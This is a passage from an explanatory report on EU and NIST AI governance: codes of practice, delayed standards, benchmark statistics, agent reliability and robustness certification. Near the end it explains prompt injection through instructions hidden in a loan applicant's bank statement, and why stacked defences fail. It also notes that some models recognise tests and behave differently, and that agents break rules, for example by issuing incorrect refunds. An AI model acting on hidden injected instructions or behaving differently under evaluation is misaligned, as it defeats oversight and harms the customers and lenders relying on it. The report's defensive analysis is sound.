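The remaining commitments concern reporting, incidents, documentation and responsibility within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on responsibility. A company must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report could turn the role requirements into a detailed checklist because it draws on practice in other safety-critical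 industries, which already know how to divide responsibility for risk. Those industries have no comparable practice for estimating the chance that a language model helps someone make a weapon.

The Code has less legal effect than a cited standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

### When the best available method is poor

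Under the Code's recitals, a company's measures will often need to be at least state of the art to count as appropriate, unless the company can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with less advanced methods. The Code's measures on evaluating models and on modelling and estimating risks directly require methods that are at least state of the art.

The exception spares companies unnecessary testing. For example, if a model fails basic questions about laboratory biology, a company should not need an expensive experiment with human volunteers to show that the model can't guide them through making a virus. But a simpler test can rule out a risk only if researchers know that a model that fails it would also fail at the dangerous task.

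By referring to the state of the art, legislators can keep a law's requirements current without amending it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and it became law in 2024, so any test written into its articles would probably have been out of date before the high-risk duties applied. A reference to the state of the art requires providers to adopt better methods as these gain acceptance. It also prevents a company from defending a weak test on the ground that it was standard five years earlier.

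The two European documents define "state of the art" differently, which affects how quickly the requirement changes. In the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC define it as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology", and add that it need not include research at an experimental stage. In the Code, the term refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. A signatory of the Code might therefore have to consider a new way to attack language models within weeks, while the lender could wait until addressing it had become generally accepted practice.

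Each definition has a drawback. Accepted practice lags behind attackers, who can act before a consensus forms. Methods at the forefront may turn out not to work, and often only a few developers have the staff and computing power to try them. Those developers then have a large say in defining the state of the art, which is also used to measure their own compliance.

A cited standard can also make the requirement lag behind research. Its text stays the same until CEN and CENELEC revise it, and it continues to carry the presumption of conformity unless the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation. If researchers broke a recommended defence the month after the standard was published, a provider could still follow the standard and keep the presumption for some time.

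The larger difficulty is that "state of the art" is a comparison with other methods. It does not tell anyone whether the best method is good enough. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has some dangerous ability. The best available test finds the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. The model passes. If *p* is the initial probability and *d* the test's rate of detection, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

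*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)] = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 9%

Although the company has used the state of the art, there is still a 9% chance that it has missed the ability. If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, that chance would be about 1.2%. The state-of-the-art clause treats both cases alike because the company used the best available test in each. In practice, the company is often in a worse position because it does not know the test's detection rate.

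Whether the company may release the model depends on its acceptance criteria and safety margin. A cautious company would conclude that a 9% chance is too high and add safeguards or hold the model back, while a less cautious one could choose a narrower margin and justify it in writing. The company therefore decides how much to allow for the test's weakness. The EU's AI Office can question that decision, but the Code doesn't specify a figure.

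The lender has a similar problem with its assistant's explanations, because the generally acknowledged state of the art includes no agreed way to verify them. The lender could argue that it had done all that anyone could. An authority could reply that a system whose reasons nobody can check should not decide on loans. The Act's reference to the state of the art does not settle which is right.

EU legislators used a better standard in the 2026 amendment, which prohibits AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also apply to image generators not built for this purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such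 images. A provider with the best filter on the market would still fail this test if users could easily get around it.

Under the second condition, the result matters as well as the effort. "Sufficiently" is still vague, but an authority can try to produce the images itself and see how often it succeeds. The same condition would be much harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because no one can count the failures.

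### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC have struggled to agree on the state of the art in time for the law to use it. By February 2026, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, and it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes unusual measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The two organisations' technical boards adopted them at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed the public Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote. They would leave comments from the Enquiry for the next version.

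CEN and CENELEC defend this as an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand. They point out that the working groups still see each draft for final comments, that the Enquiry remains open to everyone, and that work on the next version begins immediately after publication. These are real protections, and a Formal Vote is not a scientific review. The treatment of comments is more worrying, because if a researcher shows during the Enquiry that a test in the draft does not measure what it should, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the test and correct it later. Unless the Commission caught the flaw in its own review, providers could then gain a presumption of conformity by using the test.

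Despite the faster schedule, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The European Union gives the late standards as a main reason, because without them, or guidance in their place, companies would face much higher costs. Another reason is that member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

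The argument is reasonable, particularly for small companies, which can't easily work out what level of robustness is appropriate. But it also shows how much the law depends on the standards. They are legally optional, since the Act allows other ways to comply, yet legislators judged that the duties could not sensibly start without them.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo sees the underlying problem as the Act demanding too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time does not depend on that diagnosis. Sixteen extra months may be enough to finish a document, but they do not guarantee a method for verifying a language model's explanations or predicting how well it will withstand new attacks. If those methods are still missing in December 2027, the standards will have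 to leave gaps or fill them with procedures.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. In that case the Commission could issue guidance or write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute for standards. In February 2026 it had no plans for common specifications but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

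A provider that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the duties begin to apply can generally keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The reference to the state of the art does not cover such a system either, so its provider would have no new duty if better tests were developed after 2027.

### Access to the drafting

Outsiders have few ways to find out how JTC 21 decides which methods to include. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large companies dominated the committee. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents.

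The Commission refused, saying that it did not hold the minutes or a list of affiliations, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations that sell their standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission considers that a draft is not part of that law until it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude companies that build AI systems and so lose much of the necessary expertise.

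The Commission responded to the charge of dominance by citing a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also said that an association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk-management standard. This is some evidence against the complaint, but it doesn't show who writes the text or has the time to attend every meeting. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't easily check them.

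In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards.

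According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on standard-setting, which would be an opportunity to require publication of the minutes. A finished standard shows which tests the committee chose, but only the minutes and comments could show whether it left out another test because the evidence was weak, the test cost too much, or a company objected.

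## What benchmark scores can support

Standards committees and companies choosing a test for a language model usually pick a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks take few resources to run, and anyone with the items can repeat them on a new model. The AI RMF and the European rules both call for measured performance, and a benchmark score is the easiest measurement to supply.

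Suppose the supplier of the lender's language model reports that the model answered 80 of 100 questions about financial documents correctly. The lender would like to conclude that its assistant will handle customers' payslips well. Three inferences lie between the score and that conclusion:

- **From the items to similar items.** The model would also answer about 80% of other questions of the same kind correctly.
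- **From the test to the property.** A model that answers such questions correctly understands financial documents.
- **From the property to behaviour in use.** A model that understands financial documents will work reliably with real customers and loan officers.

One of these can fail while the other two hold. For instance, the model might answer 80% of all such questions correctly and still misread payslips, because the questions were clean text and the lender's customers send photographs.

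### From the test items to similar items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

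The two quantities have different standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. If an evaluator runs a model *k* times on each of *n* items, then in the standard calculation

benchmark accuracy: (standard error)² = *W* / *nk*

generalised accuracy: (standard error)² = *B* / *n* + *W* / *nk*

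Here *W* is the average variance within items, which is high when the model answers the same question differently from run to run. *B* is the variance between items, which is high when the model scores much better on some questions than on others.

Suppose the supplier's model always answers the same 80 items correctly and always fails the other 20. Every run gives 80%, so *W* is zero and the benchmark accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of zero. The variance between items is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of the generalised accuracy is therefore √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

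Another model might have an 80% chance of answering any given item correctly. It would also score about 80%, but all of its variance would be within items. With one run per item, both of its standard errors are 4 points, and with ten runs per item they fall to about 1.3 points. Extra runs would not reduce the standard error for the model that always fails the same 20 items. The supplier would need 400 items to halve it.

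Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n* without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this method gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For the model that always fails the same items, it would give a standard error of 4 points even though the evaluator knows the benchmark accuracy exactly.

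The distinction matters when the lender compares suppliers. Suppose a rival's model always answers 85 of the same 100 items correctly. It gets 12 items right that the first model gets wrong, and misses 7 that the first model gets right. The rival is certainly better on this benchmark. But the 5-point difference in generalised accuracy has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the lender can't be confident that the rival would do better on new questions. NIST warns that real models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

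Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but unusual in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a language model answers an item correctly depends on the language model's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* − *d*

The analyst estimates each language model's ability and treats item difficulties as random draws from a larger population of items. A language model whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1.4 has about an 80% chance of answering correctly.

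The researchers applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower.

The method also revealed patterns within the benchmarks that average scores hide. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table task, the models' performance varied less between runs of the same question, but more between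 questions, than on the logic task. Extra questions would therefore do more to make the score precise on the table task, and extra runs would do more on the logic task.

Mixed models give narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions about the data than plain averages do. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check those assumptions.

The standard error does not account for a badly chosen set of items. The 4-point figure depends on the 100 items being a random draw from all similar items, and benchmark makers seldom choose items that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. The review gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bars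 calculators. The exam's setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

Contamination also biases a score. It happens when test items, or close copies of them, appear in the data from which a model learned. If a model has memorised a third of the items and would answer 70% of fresh ones correctly, it scores

1/3 + (2/3 × 0.7) = 80%

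The evaluator would then calculate a confidence interval around the wrong figure. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They think contamination is the likely reason.

One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that runs volunteers' models on data their developers have never seen. An organisation can submit a model, or it can supply an unpublished data set and a task to perform on it. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all of which involve analysing images:

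- Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons: 641 trials.
- Checking variants in the human genome: 10,000 trials.
- Recognising public safety events: 3,000 trials.

Tests of this size can be quite precise. If a model has an error rate of 10% over 10,000 independent trials, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The programme's road map includes a public leaderboard that will show measures of uncertainty beside the scores.

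NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* started with results from a single model, and its growth to the hundreds of tests NIST has in mind depends on the agency's capacity and on who takes part. In the AITE FAQ, NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Keeping test items secret is a good defence against memorisation but a weaker one against gradual specialisation. Bean and colleagues describe how developers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, so their models come to fit that benchmark even if nobody cheats. A leaderboard gives developers the scores they need to do this.

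### From the test to the property

Many of the qualities that official frameworks mention, such as fairness and robustness, are constructs, which are abstract and can't be observed directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, recommends that evaluators first decide whether their claim is about a construct or a criterion, which they can measure directly. For a lender's AI assistant, the share of applications in which it misstates an applicant's income is a criterion. Its understanding of financial documents is a construct, so the lender needs a reason to believe that a 100-question benchmark measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

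Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often benchmark makers supply such a reason. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the rest, which left 522. A team of 29 experts checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each. Among their findings:

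- 78.2% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity.
- 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

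Readers of about five in six papers therefore had no statistical help in telling real differences between models from chance. The construct validity figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a paper could qualify by arguing that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs.

The percentages are approximate. For 46 papers that were each reviewed twice, agreement between the reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers of the most advanced models cite most, and the review covers nothing after 2024. The review is good evidence that published benchmarks often lack a case for their validity, but it can't show whether a particular score in a company's risk file is misleading.

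Tests often measure something in addition to the property of interest. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as a file with labelled fields. A model that reads a payslip correctly but puts the income in the wrong field would fail the item, and the evaluator might conclude that it can't read payslips. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately and allowing retries. They also recommend examining the errors, because if most are formatting mistakes, the score is a poor measure of understanding.

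A benchmark can also be valid for one claim and doubtful for a broader one. The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. Its makers also presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logic, so the reviewers would want a clearer account of how success on them relates to logical reasoning in general. An organisation that cites a maths score as evidence of sound judgement is making a much broader claim still.

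Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their checks to language models. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same construct rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that the tests can also be told apart from tests of other constructs. The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which a model's standardised score *x* on benchmark *j* is

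*xⱼ* = *λⱼf* + *eⱼ*

where *f* is the hidden capability, *λⱼ* is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and *eⱼ* is everything specific to that benchmark. If two benchmarks have nothing in common except *f*, the correlation between their scores is the product of their two *λ* values. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation should be 0.56.

An authority could use both checks on a benchmark meant to measure robustness. If the scores followed general-knowledge scores as closely as they followed other robustness scores, the benchmark would probably be measuring general ability. But passing both checks would not prove that the benchmark is valid, because several tests can share a fault. For example, if every robustness benchmark used multiple-choice questions, their scores might agree partly because some models are better at multiple choice.

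The choice of what to measure can matter more than the statistics. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, asked several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers and looked for racial bias and steering, the practice of directing people of different races to different neighbourhoods. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, concludes that the decisions that matter most come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering, so a model could do well on them and still discriminate. NFHA's staff also had to audit the raw data by hand to find invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

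NFHA's letter gives no figures, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. A high score on questions about financial documents is no evidence that the lender's assistant treats applicants equally, however small the standard error. The lender could test for equal treatment by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for an indication of the applicant's race, and comparing the recommendations.

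### From the property to behaviour in use

Even a valid test of the right property leaves open how often the system will fail in service. Testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate by counting safe trials, as in the earlier calculation for an error rate of one in a billion. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row, equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives the exact number they need for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*:

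*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = −2.9957 / −0.000100005). If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim.

By the same formula, a perfect result on 100 items shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A perfect result on the lender's 2,000 past applications would lower that limit to 0.15%. If the lender handles 200,000 applications a year, a failure rate below that limit could still mean up to 300 failures a year.

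The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. The first assumption is easy to violate. A tester could write 300 prompts and have a language model reword each one a hundred times, which makes 30,000 prompts. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 300 trials, and the limit is about 1% rather than 0.01%. The trials also stop being representative when the lender's customers change, for example because a large local employer adopts a new payslip format.

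The assumption that trials are representative fails when an attacker chooses the messages. Suppose one in a million ordinary customer messages would make the assistant reveal confidential data. A test of 30,000 ordinary messages would have a 97% chance of missing the fault. An attacker who found such a message could send it every time and publish it for others to use. The limit of one failure in 10,000 would still be correct for ordinary customers, but it would not limit the attacker's success rate. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the trials unrepresentative too.

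Ordinary benchmark scores leave out much of what an operator needs to know about failures. Researchers at Princeton University make this case in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The study used twelve metrics and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs for each task. The researchers divide reliability into four parts:

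- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way each time it gets the same task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability: whether its confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed.
- Safety: how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Agents often produced different outcomes when they repeated a task under identical conditions. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a task would complete it five times in a row only 17% of the time. Many agents coped well with real technical faults but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete correctly and which they would fail. The lender's safety plan depends on this ability, because the assistant has to recognize difficult cases to pass them to a loan officer.

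Average accuracy doesn't show whether failures are predictable. If an agent always fails on foreign payslips, the lender can send those to a specialist, but it can't do this if the agent fails on different payslips each time. Accuracy also counts a misspelt street name and a tenfold error in income as equal mistakes. The Princeton researchers had a language model check full records of the agents' work on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

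The researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly. They used a small set of benchmarks and describe the findings as preliminary. One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, had some wrong answers in its key, which made agents that were confident and correct appear overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty items, predictability scores improved for almost all agents. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between accuracy and reliability, but the argument for measuring the two separately doesn't depend on the size of that gap.

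Operators can learn some of what a benchmark leaves out only by watching the system in use. In the abstract of a March 2026 report on such monitoring, NIST describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. Monitoring has the advantage of using real cases, but it finds failures only after they happen, so it works better for loan errors that the lender can correct than for irreversible harm.

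### Official guidance on benchmark tests

NIST has begun to turn these lessons into guidance. On 30 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary, is mainly for technical staff, and applies only to evaluations in which a computer scores the answers. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

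*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, then record whether each benchmark measures that property directly or by proxy. Under the draft, the test procedure should allow fair comparison between models and resemble real use. Evaluators should think carefully before giving a model internet access, since it might look up the answers. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with answers a computer can verify, and less suited to subjective tasks or those that involve people.

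If the lender followed this advice, it could write that its assistant misstated income in 2% of 2,000 past applications, with a confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.6%, and that it had not tested the assistant on new document formats. This claim is narrower than saying that the assistant "understands financial documents", which the lender would avoid, but a loan officer or an auditor could act on it.

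AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft as of early December 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March, and official documents from other countries were still citing the initial public draft in July. Public comments called for substantial additions. The Princeton researchers want reliability to be a separate evaluation objective, with repeated runs as a basic requirement. NFHA wants tests for discrimination in areas such as housing and lending, and advice on what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm. Meanwhile, NIST has moved on to other types of evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people accomplish tasks.

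Other governments have already built on the unfinished text of AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's first guidance document was completed to coincide with its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The network's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 for much of the detail.

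The network's advice on construct validity closely follows that of Bean and colleagues, who recommend defining the property precisely, measuring its parts separately and justifying the choice of tasks. The network also warns that once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they tend to favour properties that a computer can score, and may end up measuring something other than the one they care about. Where a language model grades the answers, the network wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of the model's grades with human judgements.

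If evaluators adjust their instructions to get the best performance from a model using the same items that they use for the final score, the score will be too high. To avoid this, the network suggests dividing the items into three separate sets: a few for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

This protects against an inflated score but makes the estimate less precise. A 100-item benchmark would leave about 25 items for the final evaluation. At 80% accuracy with one run per item, the standard error of the generalised accuracy would be 8 percentage points, twice the error with all 100 items. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets matters more. For a small benchmark, an evaluator may do better to write new items for the final test.

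The European Code of Practice gives some of this advice more force. As the network notes, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations of the most capable models to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results that carry over from test conditions to real ones) and reproducibility. A signatory that offers only a benchmark score would struggle to demonstrate external validity, for the reasons the Princeton researchers give. The network's document would help the signatory run the test properly but not interpret the score, because the network left interpretation outside the document's scope.

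## Robustness and security requirements and their limits

Under the AI RMF, organisations evaluate whether their systems are "secure and resilient", and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems. These terms cover two different problems. The data may change for ordinary reasons, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or an employer redesigns its payslips, or an attacker may study the system and choose the input most likely to make it fail.

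For ordinary changes, the useful figure is an average. The company that sells X-ray software can collect images from hospitals that did not supply its training data and measure how often the model reads them correctly. For an attacker, the useful figure is the worst case. The evaluator decides which changes an attacker could make to an image, and counts the image as a success only if the model reads every allowed version correctly:

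robust accuracy = share of images that the model reads correctly in every allowed version

Suppose each image has a million allowed versions and the model misreads ten of them. Its error rate on randomly chosen versions is 1 in 100,000. An attacker who can find one of the ten misread versions for each image will succeed on every image, so the robust accuracy is zero.

In their NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, Vassilev and colleagues report that systems tuned only for accuracy tend to do badly under attack, while systems tuned to resist attack may lose accuracy and treat groups of people less fairly. They recommend comparing defences on several properties at once. Suppose model A classifies 95% of ordinary images and 40% of attacked images correctly, model B classifies 91% and 70%, and model C classifies 90% and 60%. Model C can be ruled out because B is better on both measures. Neither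 A nor B is better on both, so the choice between them depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

### A guarantee against small changes

Testers can show that an attack works, but a failed attack does not prove that all others would fail. Researchers can supply such a proof for some classifiers. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019.

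The method works with any classifier. The company makes many copies of an X-ray and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. The returned label then stays the same for every alteration of the original image smaller than

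*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1,

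*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of an altered image. An alteration of size *d* shifts the noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/σ). When *d* is 0.64, the shift is 1.28 standard deviations and both probabilities reach 50%. For any smaller alteration, the top label remains the most likely. This reasoning doesn't depend on the classifier's internal workings, so the method suits networks that are too large to analyse directly. It also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

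The company has to estimate *pA* by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the company can be 95% confident that *pA* is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 2.0, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by less than half. More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognize the image. If the company doubles σ to 1 and *pA* drops from 0.9 to 0.7, with *pB* at 0.3, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52.

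These distances are small. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, an alteration of size 0.64 spread evenly changes each pixel by about 0.3% of that range. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an alteration of size 1, which is outside the guarantee. Adding a white hospital label 20 pixels square to a dark corner of an X-ray is an alteration of size 20, about thirty times the radius. The guarantee also covers only whether the classifier's prediction changes, not whether it is correct. If the classifier missed a tumour in the original image, it provably misses it in every image within the radius too.

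According to Vassilev and colleagues, randomised smoothing usually certifies only some of the images in a test set. They name two other types of defence that have remained effective. In adversarial training, developers add examples altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. This makes the model more resistant but doesn't guarantee that it will withstand an attack. In formal verification, developers use logical methods to prove properties of the network, which takes a lot of computation and is difficult for large models. All three defences reduce accuracy somewhat or require extra computation.

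### From pixels to requests in ordinary language

The guarantee is useful for images because a tiny change in brightness does not change whether a scan shows a healthy lung or a diseased one. Language has no comparable measure of distance. "The applicant has always repaid" and "the applicant has never repaid" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while a request in English and its Japanese translation may have no characters in common.

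An attacker can also write an entirely new message. If a developer proved that its chatbot would still refuse a dangerous request after someone changed any three letters, the proof would not cover paraphrases, which are the main concern.

The right answer is also often unclear. Radiologists can usually establish whether a patient has a tumour, but a chatbot may receive an identically worded question about which medicines are dangerous together from a nurse or from a poisoner. A certificate that the chatbot always gives the same answer wouldn't help the developer decide which answer to give.

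One method of applying smoothing to language models, SmoothLLM, runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that this requires several model runs per prompt and may reduce output quality. Random alterations also cover only a few of the ways to make the same request. In 2026, certified defences are therefore still useful mainly for classifiers with numerical inputs. NIST's June 2026 advice on securing AI systems relies on continuous testing and updating, with no role for certificates.

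### Shared terms for attacks

Developers who cannot prove that a system is secure have to test it against attacks, and they need common names for those attacks to compare results. NIST first tried to provide these names in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft it later replaced with the series that includes the current taxonomy.

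In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They also give each type of attack an identifier. Suppose a loan applicant hides instructions in a bank statement to corrupt the output of a generative system already in use. The applicant controls a document that the model will read but may know nothing about the model. This is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). If a loan officer typed hostile instructions into the system, the attack would be direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018).

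The distinction matters to the lender, which can log what its officers type and discipline them but has to accept documents from strangers. With shared identifiers, the model's supplier can list the attacks it tested, and an auditor can see which ones are missing.

The taxonomy contains no guidance for the lender on what to do with this information. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance, and they deliberately do not address how organisations should weigh the attacks and the weak defences against them when deciding whether to use a system.

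They acknowledge that those defences are weak. Because many tasks have no learning method with proven security, they call the design of defences an "inherently ad hoc and fallible process". They also cite a proof that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Tests of defences often start from different assumptions, so their results can't be compared.

Stacking defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose 2% of hostile prompts get past a model's own refusals, and a separate filter misses 10% of hostile prompts. If the two fail independently, only 0.2% get past both. But the filter is often a language model too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that its failures may be correlated with those of the model it protects. If the filter misses every prompt that the main model misses, 2% still get through, the same as without the filter.

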